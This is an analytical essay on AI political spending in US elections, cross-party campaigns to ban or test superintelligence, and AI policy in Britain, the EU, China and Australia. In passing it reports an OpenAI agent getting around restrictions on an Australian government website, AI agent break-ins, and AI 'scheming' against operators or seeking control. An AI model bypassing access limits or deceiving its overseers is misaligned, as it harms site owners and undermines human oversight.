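The evidence is too weak to conclude that the industry's money hurt Graham. The money did give her opponents something to attack, and at least one ad accused data centres of bankrolling her campaign. But the network stepped in during the final weeks, when she already seemed to be in trouble, and committees that try to rescue struggling candidates will lose many races even if their ads help. Three losses are also too few to prove much. A committee that backed three candidates with even chances would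 lose all three one time in eight.

Public First's lower score, 10 wins out of 17, is just as hard to interpret, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and a candidate's party predicted the result much better than who had paid for the ads. The Democrats it backed in the most closely watched general-election races won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican arm spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing one of his primary rivals, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Singer won the nomination but lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had helped in his own primary.

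The Democratic wave inflated the populist groups' records the most. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. Both groups targeted Husted, so they had ten opponents between them, nine of whom were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Think Big had endorsed but not spent money on. A Democratic wave can't explain his loss, but one race isn't enough to show that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

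### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39 percent to 35 percent.

Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost, but that doesn't show the spending had no effect. If about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to Bores, the two would have tied. The attack ads could have decided a race that close, and Bores might have lost by much more without Public First. The effect of the ads is hard to isolate because the candidates also differed in their experience and their supporters. Lasher, for example, had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

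Even if the industry did defeat Bores, it didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's attack also made Bores famous, mobilised safety donors, and preceded the revolt at OpenAI that led Brockman to withdraw his second gift. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group, and Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

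### Choosing winners and frightening the rest

Money is most likely to change the result of a primary, where voters can't choose by party. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no measurable effect on whom Americans chose in general elections, but were more persuasive in primaries. The AI groups seem to have understood this, because about 74 percent of their spending on federal candidates through October 20 went to primaries.

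Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, spent $877,000 on ads for Aaron Flint in a Republican primary for Congress in Montana, and Flint beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, so Flint might have won easily without the ads. He lost the general election in November.

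A committee can also influence legislators it never spends money against. If those who watched Bores lose decide not to write strong AI laws, $8 million was a small price for that influence. Another pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, has drawn up a scorecard that ranks lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Fox News. Politicians can learn from such a scorecard in advance who may help or attack them.

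Deterrence is hard to measure because it would show up as bills that nobody introduces. The visible evidence is against a strong effect. JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law the month after Bores lost, and Gavin Newsom approved California's auditing laws in September, although governors with national ambitions may be harder to deter than a new state legislator. Fairshake's experience also suggests that deterrence fades. It took credit for Sherrod Brown's Senate defeat in 2024, but he later won despite the $64 million the industry spent to keep him from returning.

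The populist groups are trying to make politicians afraid to accept the industry's help. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". The Democratic National Committee may assist them. In November it presented a rule that would require presidential candidates to denounce certain ads that outside groups buy in the 2028 primaries if they want to join the party's official debates. The rule would also cover safety groups' ads, but not ads that discuss only policy or attack only Republicans.

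Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress will now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. This is plausible while AI is in the news, but lobbyists and donors tend to matter more once the public stops paying attention, for example when a committee decides what counts as an adequate audit.

### Access and changes of position

Spending on a candidate who is certain to win makes more sense as a way to be remembered by a future member of Congress than as a way to influence the election. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the request said they were donors. The AI committees don't give money directly to candidates, but a politician can easily find out who spent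 half a million dollars on supportive ads.

Both networks backed members of Congress with power over AI policy. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the main bill for a national standard. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a primary challenge from the left. The networks may have gained access, or they may have just wanted to keep an ally in Congress.

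Access to lawmakers is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, stressed after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 opponents can stop it. His network lost its competitive races, but it may still have enough allies in Congress to block or weaken a bill. Public First needs many more supporters there, including Republicans, and most of the Republicans it backed in close races won't be in Congress.

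The evidence that money changes what politicians say is weaker. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat who worries about burdening innovation, but it may have chosen him because he already held that view. Ben McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, still wants federal guardrails and says AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Byron Donalds is the clearest counterexample. After the network had spent over $2 million on him, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

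Older research also gives reason to doubt that contributions change votes. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against what donors wanted. Those studies mostly looked at much smaller gifts than the ones in AI politics, and at recorded votes, whereas donors may have more influence over a bill's details. A better test for AI would be whether legislators' statements changed more after they received help than those of similar legislators who received none.

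### Judging both sides by the same standard

Each network accuses the other of trying to buy AI policy, and both have something to gain. Investors in OpenAI may make more money if regulation is light. Anthropic may benefit from regulatory capture, as David Sacks suspects, or from a reputation for caution. Campaign Legal Center, which wants less money in elections, says both companies' leaders are among a small group of donors using their wealth to get the policies they prefer. AI workers who give to Guardrails Alliance may own shares in their employers, and the unions that support it want to protect their members' jobs.

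Colin McGlynn, who works on AI policy for the progressive group Demand Progress Action, told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would rather none of these committees existed. Since they do, he prefers to have some money on the side of regulation. His position is consistent, but it depends on his view that regulation is good, and it doesn't show that safety donors' influence is more democratic than the industry's. Any objection to secret donations and ads that hide their purpose applies to Public First as much as to Andreessen's committees.

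The two groups still differ in ways that bear on the charge. Public First backed several candidates who had already written or supported AI laws, so voters could at least look up what its donors wanted. Leading the Future backed many people with little record on AI, which looks more like an attempt to gain access. But Leading the Future has disclosed the donors behind most of its central committee's money, while half of what Public First Action raised came from donors other than Anthropic, many of them anonymous.

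Neither network wants to ban superintelligence. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and their largest donors own stakes in companies that are trying to build more capable systems. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are more hostile to the industry, but they object mainly to who controls AI. No committee of comparable size therefore backed the Sanders–Casar bill in 2026. The ads from all these groups were mostly about Trump, immigration and the cost of medicine.

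## Alliances between left and right

Prominent people on the left and right have together called for a ban on superintelligence, though no large political committee backed one in 2026. Over about a year, they produced a Senate bill on testing, two public declarations and a day of speeches in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the declarations and the speeches.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

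U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Those that refused could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

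The testers would look for loss of control, for damage to infrastructure, civil liberties and labour markets, and for "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. The duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps to start training, so the bill could cover models that a company uses only internally. Humans First wants approval before release, which would not cover those models.

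But developers would only have to take the tests, not pass them, so a company could release a model even if the department found that it schemed against its operators. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, in case it seemed likely to arrive. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. All this makes the bill easier to support, because a senator can vote to find out how dangerous the models are without deciding what to do about them.

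The left seems to have borrowed some wording from Hawley's bill. The first summary by Sanders and Casar describes matching human performance and easy modification in nearly the same phrases Hawley and Blumenthal had used a year earlier. The testing bill's definition is narrower, because a system must also be able to work on its own for long periods and be potentially able to change itself in ways that escape human control, and the definition carries no penalties.

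LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows that by June 2026 the Senate had done nothing with the testing bill since sending it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill has a sponsor from each party, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to block state AI laws, can stall it by not scheduling a vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known signers. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore signed from the right. Susan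 Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

The signers don't all interpret the Statement the same way. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". If engineers proved that a superintelligence was safe, that might satisfy Russell but not Moore. The Statement doesn't explain how to measure scientific consensus or public support, so the signers can put off this disagreement as long as nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

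The institute released a poll with the Statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it, and 5 percent favoured unregulated development. The article discloses that the institute helps fund Transformer's publisher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want to reach superintelligence first.

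### How the institute built a coalition

About 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 to agree on a longer set of principles. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The participant list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a draft for the meeting, includes the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America and Joe Allen of War Room. It also includes a moral theologian and an organiser, whom the institute employs to win over churches and unions respectively.

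The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had signed its 2017 principles for AI research, but Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests end up dominating any meeting they attend. The participants agreed on the principles quickly, and even the least popular one won 94 percent approval. That level of agreement is less remarkable because the organisers chose the guests and had already held a trial meeting in Manhattan.

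The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared in March with 33 principles. One repeats the Statement's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of the others concern more immediate problems, such as chatbots that exploit children, AI monopolies, privacy and legal liability. A teachers' union can sign for the protection of children, an evangelical group for the defence of family and faith, and an AI safety group for the prohibition. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, but their signatures don't show how many care much about superintelligence.

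The wording is also loose enough to attract people who might seem to be opponents, and the draft asked signers to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced in November 2025 that Microsoft was forming a superintelligence team, signed the text. Bannon signed it too. It says major decisions about AI's role in society should not come from "unilateral corporate or government decree", but six months later he wanted Trump to slow AI down by executive order.

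The principles don't cover China, treaties, data centres or whether federal law should override state law. They call for "independent oversight" without naming an agency, and for sharing the benefits of AI without mentioning taxes or unions. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplement that adds collective bargaining and workers' civil rights, which many conservative signers would probably have refused to endorse. Javorsky said that people at the meeting kept telling her they wouldn't be able to debate other issues if they got this one wrong.

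Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, explained the strategy to Nguyen, saying that her union might make progress on child safety by itself, but legislators would be more nervous if it came with churches and some conservatives. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) also reports an advertising campaign by the institute of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all held Senate elections that year.

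### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, the institute gathered the coalition in a Washington ballroom for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR reported an audience of nearly 300. Axios listed speakers including Senator Marsha Blackburn, Greg Casar, Alex Bores, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Bernie Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke directly after him and said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

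| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Mass unemployment and machines that escape human control | Rule by a few technology owners, and a possible catastrophe |
| Who is to blame | Billionaires, both parties in Congress, and Trump | Technology companies |
| Who should regulate | A new cabinet department that Congress creates | Trump, by executive action |
| China | Negotiate, and use export controls | Cut off chips, technology and knowledge, and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories |
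| Treaty | Trump and Xi should agree to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Isolate China first, then regulate at home |

Sanders and Bannon agree most about who is to blame, but even there they differ over Trump. Sanders told the audience that Trump's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing", while Bannon blames the companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate, as Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reported. This lets Bannon criticize the policy without criticizing Trump.

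Bannon's and Sanders's plans both depend on Trump. Bannon wants him to issue an executive order. Sanders wanted him to raise a treaty with Xi at their summit the following week (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Trump told the United Nations that week that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

Their positions on China partly overlap. The Sanders–Casar bill includes export controls, and a country can restrict trade with a rival while negotiating with it. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while working with allies to keep advanced computers from it. Chip controls might help Sanders by giving China a reason to negotiate.

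Expelling Chinese researchers is harder to fit into either man's plan. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of being a communist, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Sending home the Chinese nationals who work in American AI laboratories might prevent some spying, but it could also speed up Chinese AI, because those who already know how to train frontier models would take that knowledge with them.

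### Laws both could support

Sanders and Bannon could probably both support the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though Sanders would think it too weak. Both want companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, and both want some public ownership of AI companies. They could also agree on tighter chip controls and on prison for executives whose systems cause a catastrophe, since the Declaration Bannon signed calls for criminal penalties.

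Bannon's audience would be harder to persuade to accept a new department. In 2017 he named the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as one of the Trump administration's goals, and many of his listeners still distrust federal agencies. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal to put the tests in the existing Department of Energy avoids part of this problem. Bannon would probably oppose a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and Sanders would probably oppose a bill to expel Chinese nationals.

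But Bannon has no vote in Congress. Even if every Democrat in the next Senate supports a bill, it may need four Republican votes to end a filibuster and 11 to override a Trump veto. An override would also need about 31 Republican votes in the House. Hawley would probably support a testing law, and Blackburn's appearance at the assembly suggests she might too. Neither has endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban, and the press release introducing it, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, lists no Republican sponsor.

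### Whether the extremes meet

Some commentators explain alliances like this with the horseshoe theory, which holds that the far left and far right resemble each other more than either resembles the centre. The theory has some merit. In February 2025, Sanders and Hawley introduced a bill to cap credit card interest at 10 percent, so their shared hostility to big companies didn't begin with AI.

The theory fits the rest of the coalition badly. Blumenthal, Rice and Mullen are establishment figures, and most voters in both parties want safety rules. Some people furthest to the left reject the alliance's premise, including Emily Bender, who thinks Sanders has fallen for the industry's story. On the right, opinion depends more on attitudes to markets and government than on distance from the centre. A free-market conservative writes in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he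 shares almost all of Sanders's fears. But he is reluctant to ask for new regulation and worries that sweeping rules would freeze innovation.

An alliance of extremes should show up in votes where the two ends of Congress oppose the middle, as happened on surveillance in July 2013. Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a left-wing Democrat, tried to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They lost by only 12 votes, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats on their side and the leaders of both parties against them. Congress ended the programme two years later. There has been no comparable vote on superintelligence. The 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws isn't evidence of an alliance of extremes, because nearly everyone voted the same way.

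Joint letters from left and right are easier to get than votes. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Joint organisations have also been fragile, and one of them, Humans First, lost its left wing within weeks.

Opponents could also split the coalition by giving one member what it wants. For example, Congress could combine protections for children with a weak law on frontier models. Garcia seems to expect such an offer, since she told Axios that bereaved parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in return for a good law on children's safety online.

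Since the November elections, the most advanced joint effort in Congress has been the push for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Sanders and Bannon both favour such limits, but so do many China hawks who want American companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also has members from both parties.

The testing bill and the ban will both lapse in early January unless Congress acts first. Maria Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give a new version of the testing bill a better chance of a hearing. The ban may become more partisan, because Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress. When the sponsors reintroduce the two bills, the lists of cosponsors will show whether any Republican has joined Sanders on the ban and whether Sanders has joined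 Hawley on the testing bill.

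## Parties and movements outside the United States

In September 2026, days before Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke in Washington, more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused. The signers came from the left and the right and included John McDonnell, a Labour socialist, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service, also signed, as did 15 former ministers.

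Britain also has an alliance of left and right on superintelligence. Many of its signers are former leaders of the British establishment, unlike Sanders and Bannon, who attack the establishment.

### A British bill against superintelligence

The signers supported a bill that Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced on September 8. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

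Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by comparing a system's performance with that of people, whereas Sobel's bill defines it by what a system could do to the state. Sobel's definition avoids the argument over whether to compare AI with an average adult or the best expert. But it might cover a specialised hacking program that could disable the police, and leave out a brilliant system if its owner could reliably switch it off. Officials would also struggle to judge a system's power over them before anyone had built it. The draft in ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* deals with this partly by having the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence. It also aims for "demonstrable progress" towards an international ban.

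Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government job make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass unless the government supports them. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for November 13.

Sobel presents the ban as compatible with Labour's hopes for economic growth. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he distinguishes AI that people can use as a tool from the autonomous systems that companies say they want to build, and argues that Britain needs only the first. In PoliticsHome, he quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Sobel admits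 that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself.

### What lawmakers signed

ControlAI had been recruiting British politicians for well over a year before the bill appeared. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment posted on a forum for effective altruists, counts 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 were members of the House of Commons, or 7 percent of the chamber. ControlAI recruited the supporters through more than 160 meetings, most of which it got by contacting politicians it did not know.

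These politicians signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The statement does not call for a ban, although reports of the campaign often describe the politicians as opponents of superintelligence.

| What politicians supported | Supporters | What it asks for |
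|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement | 125 by May 2026 | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| Amendment to a cybersecurity bill, spring 2026 | 11 MPs | Emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems |
| Letter to Burnham, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | A ban on superintelligence and a treaty |

The numbers don't reliably measure which policy is more popular, because ControlAI spent many months collecting names for the statement, while the letter followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Still, 70 lawmakers backed a ban very soon after Sobel introduced it, which suggests that opinion in Parliament had hardened.

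Supporters of the statement include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI; Anneliese Dodds of Labour; and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. ControlAI also lists Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. McDonnell and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. It would have required data centres to install the means to shut down and to hold regular drills, and would have allowed operators to challenge an order in the High Court. The government rejected the idea.

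The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On January 8, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). He was following up a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what the government would do to bring about an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that even the military powers have reason to agree, because each could lose control of its own weapons.

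### The British parties

Labour made the firmest promise, pledging in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government has not introduced such a law.

The Conservatives raised the subject earlier. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, used the word superintelligence and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He founded the institute that tests frontier models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, but he also said Britain should not rush to regulate. The party's 2024 manifesto contains no policy on superintelligence, and Fairfax and Camrose don't speak for the party.

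Reform UK, the national populist party led by Nigel Farage, didn't address superintelligence in its 2024 manifesto either. Its closeness to Trump doesn't mean it agrees with him about AI, since Bannon is also close to Trump and disagrees with him about it.

The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto proposed a regulatory framework for AI across the economy, without singling out superintelligence. Ed Davey, the party's leader, questioned Burnham about the danger in September 2026, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

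The Greens published a five-point plan the same week. According to Radio Royal's *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings*, the party wants a worldwide body to regulate AI development, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, public money for AI that serves the public, protections for workers, and British infrastructure to replace American technology. The plan doesn't include a ban on superintelligence. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, agreed that AI needs regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords".

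A missing policy isn't evidence that a party wants superintelligence built. Parties wrote their 2024 manifestos two years before the break-ins, when few voters were asking about the subject. An MP's missing signature can mislead as well. By convention, British ministers don't publicly oppose government policy, so more than a hundred MPs with government jobs would have risked those jobs by signing the September letter.

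### Labour in government

Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, treated AI mainly as a source of growth. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), he wrote about productivity and better public services. As late as July 2026, when asked in the Lords about AI legislation, a minister promised a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

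Burnham took office that month with other priorities. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table but rejected Sobel's ban. On October 1, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

By November 30, Burnham sounded much more worried, telling MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute had written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models, though it considered the outcome "highly uncertain" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A cyberattack had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

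Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it.

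His central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. A developer could accept that and still build a superintelligence, as long as it claimed to have the system under control. Sobel answers that developers don't know how to control AI smarter than themselves, so nobody should let them try. The compact would come closer to a ban if it forbade companies to continue until outside experts were satisfied, but the four guardrails don't cover what happens when a system fails the check.

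### The European Union

The European Union already has the kind of law that Labour promised. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act generally requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to test them, reduce serious risks and report accidents. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead pause development at that threshold. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess.

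The main groups in the Parliament that passed the Act agreed more about powerful models than about surveillance. In April 2023, soon after the American pause letter, twelve members working on the law, from the centre-right to the Greens, called for a world summit on very powerful AI, though they found parts of the pause letter alarmist. Two months later, the centre-right European People's Party tried to allow the police some use of live facial recognition, while groups to its left wanted a complete ban.

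The dispute over regulating powerful models was largely between the European Parliament and national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, led respectively by a centrist, a social democrat and a nationalist, proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Industrial interests explain the alliance better than ideology does, since France and Germany both had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, although this explanation fits Italy less well.

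These votes are a poor guide to the present Parliament, which was elected in June 2024. Patriots for Europe, the group that includes France's National Rally and Italy's League, formed after that election. A vote against the AI Act also may not reflect a party's view on superintelligence, since the party might have objected to the Act's rules on hiring software or to EU regulation in general.

Giorgia Meloni, who leads the nationalist Brothers of Italy, shows that national populists can accept international rules on AI. As prime minister, she told the United Nations in September 2023 that the world needed global governance to keep the technology within ethical limits. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised her government on AI, also advised the Vatican, whose teaching has also influenced American conservatives. Meloni's speech did not propose prohibiting superintelligence, and Italy's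 2025 AI law, which deals with matters such as medicine, work and harmful deepfakes, does not prohibit it.

In Germany, Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the Greens in parliament, has called for a moratorium on new AI "applications". Read literally, the proposal could stop a new hospital program while leaving a laboratory free to train a stronger model. *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* quotes his view that humanity's survival must not depend on the whims of "a handful of tech oligarchs", language similar to Sanders's. Von Notz also wants the United Nations to coordinate minimum rules and closer supervision of the laboratories.

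His party hadn't adopted that position when its members were drafting a motion on AI for their national congress. Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, one proposed amendment, would limit new data centres to 25 megawatts. The largest training centres use hundreds of megawatts, so the limit would make it hard to train a frontier model at a single new site in Germany. However, the amendment was meant to save energy, land and water, and it had 18 of the 91 co-sponsors it needed.

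Others on the German left share Emily Bender's view that superintelligence is a sales pitch. In *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, written for a circle named after the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler, Fersen (2026) says that much of the German public thinks so too. Fersen objects that companies sell superintelligence as a product but fight the warnings about it, so people who dismiss the warnings are helping the companies. ControlAI's German campaign is at an early stage. Its *Campaign Statement* names one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves, and contains a sentence about what "Canada should negotiate", apparently left over from another campaign.

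### China and Australia

The Chinese Communist Party talks about both controlling AI and spreading it through the economy. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control. In 2024, a safety framework from a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. That same year, the Party's leadership promised a system for supervising AI safety.

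Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi as telling a conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control". Those words could justify halting a dangerous project if they are meant as a requirement, but they are only reassurance if meant as a prediction. They are also very close to Burnham's principle, which suggests that Britain and China could both sign a compact containing that principle without agreeing on any limit.

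None of these Chinese texts bans superintelligence, and Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, said in 2025 that it wanted to build one. China's foreign ministry answered Dario Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing may have objected more to his plan to keep democracies ahead than to his warnings. The Party faces no opposition in elections, so outsiders can't learn from a campaign or a recorded vote whether its leaders disagree.

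Australia's governing Labor Party is on the left, and the country has no frontier AI developer. In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. It also banned children under 16 from the main social media platforms, which shows it was willing to confront American technology companies over a harm that parents could see.

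A country can be exposed to the mistakes of AI developers based elsewhere. LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* describes how an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government website while looking for information about public spending on medicines. The Australian government was not aware of any access to personal medical records. An Australian ban on training superintelligence would not have prevented this, because OpenAI developed the agent outside Australia.

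### Why the politics differ

A government with a frontier AI developer in its country has something to lose from strict rules, which helps explain what France and Germany did in 2023. Britain's case is more complicated because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Britain therefore hosts some of the most advanced research without controlling the company that pays for it. The argument for building superintelligence before China does dominates Washington, but it is much weaker in London because British ministers cannot plausibly promise to do it.

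Britain depends on American companies for access to their models. Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted one set of global standards, on the same day that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control". But Burnham didn't join an initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, thought the AI Security Institute's special access to American models was part of the reason. Radio Royal mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If companies can do that, Britain's access depends on their continued goodwill. Ministers have threatened to require access by law.

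The British institute still gives the government independence from companies, since Burnham could cite a warning from his own officials instead of relying on a company's word. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about an eighth of the British institute's.

Campaign money has fewer uses in Britain than in the United States. A party contesting every seat in Great Britain may spend about £34 million in the year before a general election, well below the $76 million that one American industry committee had raised by mid-October. Britain also bans political advertising on television and radio, and party members or officials choose most candidates, so there are no open primaries to advertise in. France bans corporate gifts to parties, though Germany allows them.

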